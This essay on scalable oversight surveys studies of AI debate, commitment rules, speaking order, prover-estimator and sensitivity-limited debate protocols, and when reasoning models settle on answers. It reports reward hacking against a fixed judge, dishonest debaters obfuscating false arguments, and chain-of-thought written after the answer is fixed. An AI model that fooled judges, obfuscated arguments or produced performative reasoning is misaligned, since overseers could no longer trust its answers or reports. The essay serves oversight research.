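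Hiding the judge works only if the model hasn't already learned which answers that judge accepts. A model that faces the same judge throughout training can learn this without any description of the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker, unchanging judge model accepted its solution. With no opponent, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of getting better at the task.

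The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic read each finished solution and tried to refute it. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed at that level through many more training steps. A model trained on the true answers, which an overseer usually doesn't have, reached 77.3%.

The model committed to its solution first with or without the critic, so commitment alone didn't stop it from learning to fool the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, because longer objections swayed the judge. The researchers controlled this with word limits of up to 150 words, but the limits cut short some explanations that might have helped the judge.

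### What taking sides costs

Once a model has a side to defend, it tends to become surer that it will win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned ten models to sides in 60 debates on policy questions. After each of three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, placing the first bet before seeing anything from its opponent. The researchers then repeated the exercise with models debating copies of themselves.

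| Setting | After opening speech | After rebuttal | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, each bet shown to the opponent | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

The two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so an accurate average can't exceed 50% in any cell of the table. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both models ended by putting their own chance at 75% or more. People also overestimate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put theirs at 65% on average. One would expect hearing the other side's case to lower these estimates at least some of the time, but the models' average rose after every round.

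These bets are about winning, and a debater could expect to win while doubting its own case. Every model also had a side, so the experiment can't show that commitment caused the rise. It does show that the confidence debaters state late in a debate is nearly useless to a judge, because both will often say they are very likely to win. An overseer who wants to use a model's confidence should record it with the answer, before the model has written any argument, since the first bets were already too high. Asking debaters to think about why their opponent could win also helps. With that instruction, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% over a debate.

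A second drawback is that a debater with a fixed answer can't concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied difficult questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. In the standard debate, each model had to defend its first answer to the end, and a weaker judge then picked the right answer 49.2% of the time, about what chance would give. In the other format, the models worked together to find the exact point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer after each exchange. The judge then picked the right answer 62.1% of the time.

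The freedom to concede can't be credited with all of the 12.9 points, because the models in the second protocol also shared a goal and were told to look for the source of their disagreement. The researchers assume that the models are trying to be honest, and they don't claim that the method is safer than debate when a model lies. The method also introduces a failure they call the agreement trap, in which both models settle on the wrong answer and the judge usually accepts it because neither model objects.

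Under their rule, a model may keep its answer or switch to its opponent's, but it may not introduce a third. In the holiday debate described earlier, Alice could give up Alaska and accept Bali, but she couldn't switch to Hawaii. This lets an honest debater admit a mistake while blocking the move that made the liar in the digit game so hard to beat.

An overseer can combine this with the lock by keeping both first answers on record and letting either side concede but not give a new answer. If one of the models might be lying, someone should check any concession before accepting it, because the liar may have talked an honest debater out of the right answer.

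## Fixing the arguments before the opponent replies

Debaters who have committed to an answer can still adapt their arguments for it, to a degree that depends on the order of turns. Simultaneous turns make both debaters commit to an argument before reading the other's, while sequential turns make only the first speaker do so.

### The advantage of speaking second

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simple debate in which two debaters take turns revealing facts. The judge can take in only a limited number of facts and ends with a belief between 0 and 1, which one debater wants to be high and the other low. Speaking second never hurts in this game, because the second debater can choose each fact after seeing the opponent's latest one.

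How much it helps to fix the arguments before the opponent replies depends on how the facts combine. If every fact is an independent piece of evidence, both sides reveal their strongest facts, and the order makes no difference. At the other extreme, suppose the question is whether a machine has an odd number of faulty parts. All its parts are faulty, but the judge expects nearly all of them to work. Each faulty part a debater reveals reverses the judge's answer, so whoever speaks last wins.

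An overseer can test a debate by running it twice, with a different debater speaking last each time. Suppose the judge's belief ends at 0.7 in one order and 0.4 in the other. These differ by 0.3, so the judge must be wrong by at least 0.15 in at least one order. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

Carro and colleagues looked for the effect in the debates on moral questions described earlier. They ran 290 sequential debates for each of the six possible pairings of four models. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates per pairing. In five of the six pairings it won far more, by margins they call highly significant. With 290 debates, a win rate becomes statistically significant at about 56%, so the second speaker's rate must have been higher. The exception was the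 most lopsided pairing, in which OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 76% of the time.

Speaking order may not explain all of this, because the first speaker had also chosen its side. The description of the judge often led it to give up the position it believed in, which would have left the second speaker with the side that models argue for more persuasively. Having each model open some of the debates doesn't separate the two effects, because the model that opened always chose the sides.

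Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. This is compatible with an advantage for the second speaker, because the advantage helps honest and dishonest debaters alike. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in simultaneous debates, and speaking second raises a debater's chance of winning by six percentage points. The judge will be right 76% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 64% when it speaks first. If a coin toss decides the order, the average is still 70%, so an overseer who looks only at the average will miss the effect.

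Kovařík and Carey note that some real debates may even favour the first speaker, because what a judge hears first can affect how they interpret everything after it. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a bias towards the first speaker in debates where several models respond to one another in turn.

An overseer therefore can't correct for speaking order by assuming that one position is better. It is safer to run each sequential debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, as *When Order Matters* does. Swapping the speeches in a finished transcript won't work, because the second speaker's arguments respond to the first speaker's. In a simultaneous round neither speech depends on the other, so the overseer can show the judge the same two speeches in both orders. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns because of evidence that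 sequential turns favour the second speaker.

### What simultaneous turns give up

The price of simultaneous turns is fewer replies. In a debate of three rounds, the difference is as follows.

| Format | Opposing speeches the first debater can answer | Opposing speeches the second debater can answer | Speeches that nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sequential | 2 | 3 | 1 |

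In a debate with a single simultaneous round, neither side replies to the other. The format is fair to both debaters, but it prevents them from refuting a lie as soon as it appears. The television example showed how much a judge can lose when the second speaker isn't free to reply.

Simultaneous turns also let both debaters make a false claim in the last round, when it is too late for a reply. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that limits this in debates about detective stories. In the final pair of speeches, debaters could reinterpret the evidence already presented but couldn't introduce anything new. An overseer can combine this rule with a simultaneous opening and sequential turns in the middle, so that both sides commit to their main case before hearing the other's but still have time to attack the other's case.

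### Keeping a record of claims

A debater that has committed to its opening argument may still depart from it later. Kovařík and Carey suggest recording each debater's commitments. They borrow the idea of "effect rules" from argumentation theory. These rules specify how each new argument changes the speakers' commitments. Under such rules, a debater loses if it contradicts its answer or an earlier claim, or if it makes a claim that the judge can check and find false.

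In their example, two debaters argue over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. The first debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear. The second replies that the patch is a collar on an otherwise white cat, and that a particular pixel is white, which would be impossible if it were part of a brown ear. The first debater says that pixel is brown, and the judge inspects it.

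Each claim in this exchange limits what its speaker can say next. The first debater can't change where it said the ear is once the argument goes against it. The second has accepted that the patch is brown, so it has contradicted itself if the disputed pixel lies inside the patch. The judge can decide a question about the whole picture by checking one pixel because the record connects that pixel to the debaters' larger claims.

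Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to the success of debate, since a debater that describes the world accurately should find it easier to stay consistent. However, they propose this for later work, and their mathematical results don't cover it. The method also depends on somebody noticing contradictions, which is harder when the claims are vague and impossible when a liar's claims never contradict one another.

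### When neither side can find the flaw

Many debate protocols are recursive. One debater breaks its claim into smaller ones, the other picks one of these to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious weakness of these protocols called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that at least one part must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

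*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose someone multiplies two very large primes, and a debater claims that the result is prime. Its opponent can quickly show that this is false, because testing whether a number is prime doesn't require finding its factors. The debater then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. To pick out a false claim, the opponent has to know roughly where a factor lies, and no known method finds factors of such numbers efficiently.

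Making the debater commit doesn't help an opponent that can only guess, as with the 1,000-step argument earlier. If each round offers ten claims and one is false, an opponent that guesses will follow the error through five rounds only once in 100,000 debates. The problem also arises in practice, since obfuscated arguments emerged on their own in Barnes's earlier experiments.

One remedy is to require a much larger commitment. *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proposes a protocol in which a debater must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An opponent can then find the faulty step without solving a harder problem than the debater did. But a coding agent would have to document how and why every piece of its program works. This gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that most of the argument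 can remain unwritten.

### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. A debate runs as follows.

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
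2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into sub-claims, and an agreed rule determines what the answer would be for any combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each sub-claim as true or false, and the rule turns the marks into an answer. The prover gains if the answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
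5. The prover chooses one sub-claim to pursue. The estimator's probability for that sub-claim becomes the one in dispute, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Each side commits just before it would learn something useful. The estimator can't change a probability once the prover has called it too high, and the prover can't change its objection once it has seen the next set of probabilities.

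The rewards work like a bet at the estimator's odds. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 70% chance of being true in the last round, and the prover bets that this is too low. The prover gains 0.3 if the person finds the claim true and loses 0.7 otherwise. When 70% is accurate, these gains and losses cancel out on average, so the prover can expect to gain only if it has information that the estimator lacks.

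This removes the reward for obfuscation. Suppose a false conclusion rests on ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with its view that the conclusion is false, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. Whichever sub-claim the prover pursues is probably true, in which case the estimate was too low by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. The honest side wins here even if nobody can locate the flaw, whereas it would lose in ordinary recursive debate.

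### Stability and the correction of July 2026

The new protocol makes it harder for an honest prover to defend a true conclusion. Suppose the conclusion depends on 100 steps that are all correct. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one step is wrong but that it doesn't know which. It gives each step a 99% chance of being correct and denies the conclusion entirely. The prover can challenge only one step at a time, and each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so no challenge exposes a large error. An honest estimator would say the same about an obfuscated argument, so the protocol provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

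*Avoiding Obfuscation* therefore guarantees success only for an honest prover whose argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being marked wrongly. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can overturn the conclusion every time. When the question is whether most of a large set of studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4.

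The first version of the paper, from 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim given others). The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each sub-claim alone). In the 100-step example, each step's marginal probability is off by one percentage point. But given that the other 99 steps are correct, the estimator's statement implies that the last one is certainly wrong, which is off by 100 points. The prover can barely exploit this larger error, because the debate continues with the marginal probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

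An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest prover, because an honest estimator can still beat one on average. The protocol therefore errs by rejecting true conclusions. It suits questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence better than mathematical proofs, in which one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. The paper suggests proving mathematical sub-claims separately in Lean, so that a computer can check them.

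The estimator's task is also demanding. The theorem's bound on the computation it needs contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and a billion for ten. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may fail on a particular one.

### Fixing every sub-claim before the draw

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater, Alice, commits to true or false for every sub-claim, and the second, Bob, picks one sub-claim at random. All parties agree beforehand on the rule that combines the sub-claims and on a limit for how sensitive an argument may be.

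1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She breaks it into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. If the rule, applied to her marks, doesn't give her own answer, she loses at once.
3. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her marks. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. Alice must now defend her mark for that sub-claim, and they return to step 2.
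5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if her mark was right.

Suppose Alice claims that a majority of the 90 published papers in some field support a statistical assumption, and she marks 60 of them as supporting it. If she is wrong, at most 45 papers support it, so at least 15 of her marks are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he checks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false mark. With ten independent draws, his chance of finding at least one is at least 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%.

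These odds depend on Alice marking every paper before the draw. Suppose she says only that 60 papers support the assumption, and marks each paper only after Bob draws it. She can then mark every drawn paper truthfully and claim that any paper that doesn't support the assumption was one of the 30 she never counted. Bob's chance of catching a false mark drops from 1/4 to zero. His only remaining clue is that about half of the drawn papers support the assumption instead of two thirds, and ten draws are too few to tell these proportions apart reliably.

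Alice's marks also have to show more than a bare majority. If she marks 50 of 99 papers as supporting the assumption, a single false mark could have turned a minority into a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The table shows how quickly his chances of finding a false mark fall as her claimed majority narrows, assuming that the claim is false and that she has made as few false marks as possible.

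| Papers Alice marks as supporting | Sensitivity | Chance that one draw finds a false mark | Chance that ten draws find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 44% | 99.7% |
| Two thirds | 4 | 25% | 94% |
| 60% | 6 | 17% | 84% |
| 55% | 11 | 9% | 61% |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 2% | 18% |

The sensitivity in the second column is the ρ in the definition of stability, and computer scientists call it fractional block sensitivity. Bob can choose his probabilities so that one draw has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding one of the false marks Alice used to change the outcome, whichever marks those are. He calculates both ρ and the probabilities by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

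With a limit of 4, Alice loses if she relies on 50 of 99 papers, even if exactly 50 support the assumption. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction when people have to judge the parts, because an argument deserves suspicion anyway if a single misjudged paper could overturn it.

The limit also blocks the argument about prime numbers. That argument needs all ten ranges to be free of factors, so its sensitivity is 10, which exceeds the limit, and Alice loses even if no one finds a factor. She could stay within the limit by using four ranges at a time. But for a 600-digit number, she would then need about 1,000 rounds to narrow the ranges to single candidates, and the rules fix the number of rounds in advance.

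### What the new protocol costs

Each extra round makes a lie harder to catch. If the sensitivity is ρ in each of d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, so it takes about 183 debates to reach the 94% chance of catching a lie that ten draws gave in a single round. This is still far less work than checking everything, since three rounds with 99 sub-claims each would produce almost a million claims to judge.

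Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Their guarantees are also stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, because they hold for each question and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Neither paper reports experiments with language models, so nobody yet knows how well models would follow these rules.

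The proofs also assume the person's verdict is correct. If the person misjudges one paper in 20, and Alice loses when any of ten drawn papers fails the check, an honest Alice will lose 40% of the time. If the overseer rejects her claim only after two failures, she loses about 9% of the time. Under that rule, a dishonest Alice who marks two thirds of the papers as supporting, with as few false marks as possible, still gets caught about 81% of the time.

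An overseer could apply the same method to an AI agent that reviews scientific literature, without running a full debate. The overseer should first settle which papers belong on the list, so that the agent can't create a comfortable majority by leaving out papers that disagree. The agent then gives a verdict on every paper, the overseer locks the list, and a person checks ten papers drawn at random from those the agent marked as supporting its claim. If the majority is very narrow and the question is important, the person can check all the supporting papers instead of rejecting the claim.

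## Asking for the answer before the reasoning

An overseer with only one model and no opponent to argue with it can still impose a commitment by making the model state its answer before it writes any reasoning. This keeps the answer from drifting towards whatever is easiest to defend, but the model also can't use the reasoning to work out its answer.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied a question that shows the problem. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive because the car must be there, but models mostly recommend walking. An overseer could ask a model this question in three ways.

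| What the overseer asks for | Accuracy | What the reasoning can show |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, then the reasons | Lower on problems that take several steps | How well the model can defend an answer it has already given |
| The reasons, then the answer | Usually the highest | How the model reached its answer, if the reasoning is faithful |
| An early answer kept private, then reasons and a final answer | The same as with reasons first | The same, and also whether the answer changed along the way |

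In the private version, the overseer asks one copy of the model for an immediate answer and hides that answer from the copy that does the reasoning.

If a model gives its answer first, the reasoning that follows is a defence of that answer. A judge can check the facts and logic of that defence but shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model arrived at "walk". Reasoning that comes before the answer may be such a record, but the model may also have settled on "walk" beforehand and written the reasoning to defend it. The private early answer helps the judge tell which happened.

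### What answering first does to accuracy

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a model that has to answer first picks its answer without any written working. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured how much this lowers accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved about 23% of them when it answered first, 67 percentage points fewer than when it reasoned first. On two other problem sets the drop was smaller but still at least 22 points.

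A judge's accuracy can look good even after a loss of this size. In the accuracy formula given earlier, p would fall from about 0.9 to 0.23. A judge who rejected every answer would then be right 77% of the time, but the overseer would have no answers to use.

A model doesn't always settle the parts of its response in the order they appear on the page. Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA, a diffusion model, which starts from a blank response and fills in the tokens it is most confident about, wherever they appear. Answering first lowered its GSM8K score by only about two points, though it solved only about 55% of the problems. Even with the answer at the top of the page, the model filled it in after about 10 of 256 steps on simple sums and after about 203 on the hardest formulas. When the researchers made it fill in tokens from left to right, the answer to the hardest formulas appeared after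 about 13 steps. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tests the effect of this timing directly by keeping the answer's position blank for a fixed period while the model fills in the rest.

A model that writes a long chain of thought before its visible reply has already done its reasoning when the reply begins, so telling it to start the reply with the answer changes only the layout. To get an answer without reasoning, the overseer has to switch the reasoning off or cut it short.

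Overseers often impose the order with a template, such as a JSON form in which the "answer" field comes before the "reasons" field, but the template itself can lower accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares asking for JSON with enforcing it, which means blocking any token that would break the format. Asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate), and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. An overseer who saw the drop on the Llama model might blame the early answer when the blocked tokens caused it.

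The remedy in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) is to let the model reason in ordinary language and put only the finished answer into the required format. With the same reasoning in both cases, Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.8% on a letter task with unconstrained plain text and 91.6% with enforced JSON. The remedy also weakens the main practical argument for answering first, that a program can find the answer more easily. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that answer-first replies caused fewer processing errors, but a little extra training removed almost all of these errors in both orders.

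### Measuring when the answer settles

Asking for an early answer does no harm if the model has already settled on it, so an overseer would like to know when the model settles. One way to find out is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes). Cox and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the last token before the chain of thought. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism.

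On most tasks, these probes had an AUC (area under the curve) above 0.9. If we randomly pick one question that the model will go on to answer with yes and one that it will answer with no, the AUC is the probability that the probe gives the "yes" question the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 doesn't necessarily predict 90% of answers correctly, because its accuracy also depends on the cutoff between high and low scores.

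A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model might not use it. Steering tests whether it does by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues found that this flipped the answer much more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did. By Jo's account, it flipped the answer in over half of cases.

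The reasoning then often changed to fit. In one example, Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. After steering, the model wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and concluded that Ada could have come first. In another, the model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* also found that steered models argued for the answer they had been pushed towards, but found less of this on step-by-step mathematics.

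These models had settled on their answers only loosely. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. When they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of the answers to the anachronism questions changed. An internal commitment therefore does not bind a model the way a recorded one does.

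The other common method is to interrupt the reasoning and force an answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this before the first sentence of reasoning and after each sentence. Across four tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in an average of only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. The results varied widely between tasks.

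| Task | Answer changed at least once | Changed, ignoring brief flips |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 80.6% | 76.5% |

Requiring this model to say which tool it will use before it reasons would do almost no harm, but if it had to give a number that early, the recorded answer would in about four cases out of five be one it would otherwise have revised at least once.

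### Forced answers and finished answers

A forced answer can also misrepresent a model's progress. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, stopped Qwen3-32B after the first tenth of its reasoning on 500 mathematics problems. From that point, they demanded an answer and, separately, let the model continue freely eight times. On 70% of the problems, at least six of the eight continuations reached the right answer, but the forced answer was right on only 34%.

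According to the paper's abstract, forcing failed on 42% of the cases in which free continuation succeeded. The paper reports 208 such failures, which is 42% of all 500 problems but about 59% of the roughly 350 on which free continuation succeeded.

One problem asked for the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50. Wang and Zhu describe this as a model that knows the answer before it can say it. The evidence supports a weaker reading, that the model will very probably reach −50 if allowed to finish the calculation but may not have reached it yet. An overseer who demanded answers at this point would get the forced ones, and accuracy would drop from 82% to 34%.

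Tests that tamper with the reasoning have a different weakness. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) changed single digits in gpt-oss-20b's written working for sums such as 111 + 435. If the model relied on its working, the next number should have changed to match, but on average it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version just about half the time.

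When Kang and colleagues made the same change in the middle layers of the network, after the early layers had processed the original digits, the altered number carried through to the answer much more often. They conclude that the model detects a suspicious digit and works around it. The first test may therefore understate how much the model relies on its working when nobody interferes.

### Why the studies disagree

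*The belief-action gap in language model agents* provides the clearest evidence that models don't always settle on an answer early. In it, gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Over 1,276 decisions, the researchers forced the model to choose among the four possible moves at many points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random pick, so an answer demanded at the start would have been close to a guess.

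Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, probes could often read the final answer from the very beginning, long before another model reading the text could identify it. On the science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the text went on. This difference was very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and less so for gpt-oss-120b, which still showed some early commitment to an answer on the science questions.

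The results also vary by model. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on gpt-oss-20b, the model from the grid study, their probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering hardly changed any answers. Training a model to reason may move more of the decision into the reasoning. Greater size seems to have the opposite effect on recall questions. Boppana and colleagues found that larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 tended to settle on an answer earlier, presumably because they had already learned more of the answers.

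The studies also count different things as settled.

| Study | Task | What counts as settled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Yes/no questions | A probe can predict the answer before any reasoning | AUC above 0.9 on most tasks |
| Datta and colleagues | Four mixed tasks | The forced answer never changes | 68% of queries |
| Wang and Zhu | Mathematics | At least six of eight free continuations are right | 70% of problems, a tenth of the way in |
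| *The belief-action gap* | Moves on a grid | The preferred move doesn't change again | About halfway |

These results are compatible. A probe may predict the answer the reasoning will reach while forced answers still vary, just as an observer can often predict the winner of a chess game between unequal players before they have chosen their moves.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give the most exact definition of commitment. For a yes/no question, they take the logarithm of the probability that the model would now continue with "yes" and subtract the logarithm for "no". The model has committed at the first point where this difference is at least 2 in favour of its eventual answer (odds of about 88 to 12) and the favoured answer doesn't change again before it appears in the text. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B committed 17 to 31 tokens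 before its answer was readable, even when that answer was wrong. Steering moved the difference but didn't reliably change what the model wrote.

### How much the reasoning is worth as evidence

Even when a model settles on an answer late, it often does so before the text shows it. In the grid study, 753 decisions contained an explicit statement of the chosen move. In all but about one in a thousand of these, the model's preference had stabilised before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone reading the reasoning would have seen apparent deliberation after the model had already decided.

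Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured this delay in nine models on seven sets of problems. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the model's activations already favoured the right answer and whether the text had stated it. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% to 92% across pairings of model and problem set. Most of the mismatches they flagged were steps written after the answer had stabilised. Replacing such steps with unrelated text barely changed accuracy.

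Li and colleagues also found that the problems on which reasoning helped most tended to show the worst agreement. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that reasoning is more genuine on hard questions, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues tracked only the right answer, while Boppana and colleagues tracked whichever answer the model eventually gave. Reasoning can improve an answer without giving an overseer an accurate record of when the model reached it.

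Some parts of the reasoning deserve more trust. Boppana and colleagues counted the places where DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation. These were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was low at some point as in those where it was high throughout. In one example, the model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe soon predicted, with 90% confidence, an answer that fitted Python 2. The model then wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. If the model had been required to answer before reasoning, it would have committed to the wrong answer.

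### Errors that an early answer entrenches

An imposed early answer does the most harm when the model then builds on it. Zhang, Press and colleagues found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. When the researchers asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. The models had the knowledge to reject most of these claims but made them anyway to justify the answers they had already given.

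Newer reasoning models seem better at recovering from an early error, at least in arithmetic. Kang and colleagues planted a wrong digit in gpt-oss-20b's working, let the model continue, and checked 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong sum in only 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right sum without acknowledging the error, either by ignoring it or by adding a pointless step that cancelled it out. These results don't show that an early wrong answer would be harmless, because the model was free to correct its working but could not change a binding answer.

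Jo's car-wash experiment tested how a structured answer format affects Qwen3-8B. With no extra instructions, the model recommended walking to the car wash in 17 of 20 attempts. When the prompt gave it a role and a mandatory format with a slot for "Action", it recommended walking in all 20, whether or not it could think beforehand. Jo suggests that filling in the slot commits the model to its answer.

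The evidence for this is thin. With the role alone, the model already made the error of recommending walking in 90% of attempts, so the format could have changed only about four of the 40 attempts, and in at least one of those four the model had made no clear recommendation. When the prompt also described the user and the model could think first, 15% of attempts avoided recommending walking, with or without the format. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) supports the claim more directly, using the same question. Its central finding is that the same format stops helping once the prompt makes the model put its conclusion first.

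Thinking time didn't improve Qwen3-8B's answers either, although at first it seemed to. In Jo's first run, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off many responses before they finished, and these counted as not recommending walking. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent improvement disappeared. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a similar false result from cut-off thinking. Anyone who compares early answers with reasoned ones should check that the reasoning wasn't cut off.

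### A first answer the model can see

A model may stick to an early answer even if nobody makes it binding. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave the models advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the others the researchers replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed with it or contained no recommendation.

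Changing answers less often isn't always worse. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were noise, since a model may answer the same question differently by chance. The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, and seeing their first answer reduces this. But an overseer who wants a real second opinion from the model should hide its first answer from it.

The grid study more recently tested how strongly a written claim influences a model by adding one sentence to gpt-oss-20b's unfinished reasoning, asserting that its second-favourite move was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6%. A model that hasn't yet worked out its answer is therefore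 easily swayed by a sentence that states one, and a rule that demands the answer first puts such a sentence into the text at that stage.

### When to measure and when to bind

These results favour collecting early answers privately, as a measurement. The overseer asks fresh copies of the model, perhaps ten times, for an immediate answer with reasoning switched off. Other copies, which never see those answers, reason freely before giving theirs. The overseer needs repeated answers because they vary by chance. If the immediate answer is "walk" in seven tries out of ten, two such answers will disagree 42% of the time, so a single mismatch with the final answer means little. Ten early answers of "walk" and eight final answers of "drive" would be good evidence that the reasoning changed the outcome.

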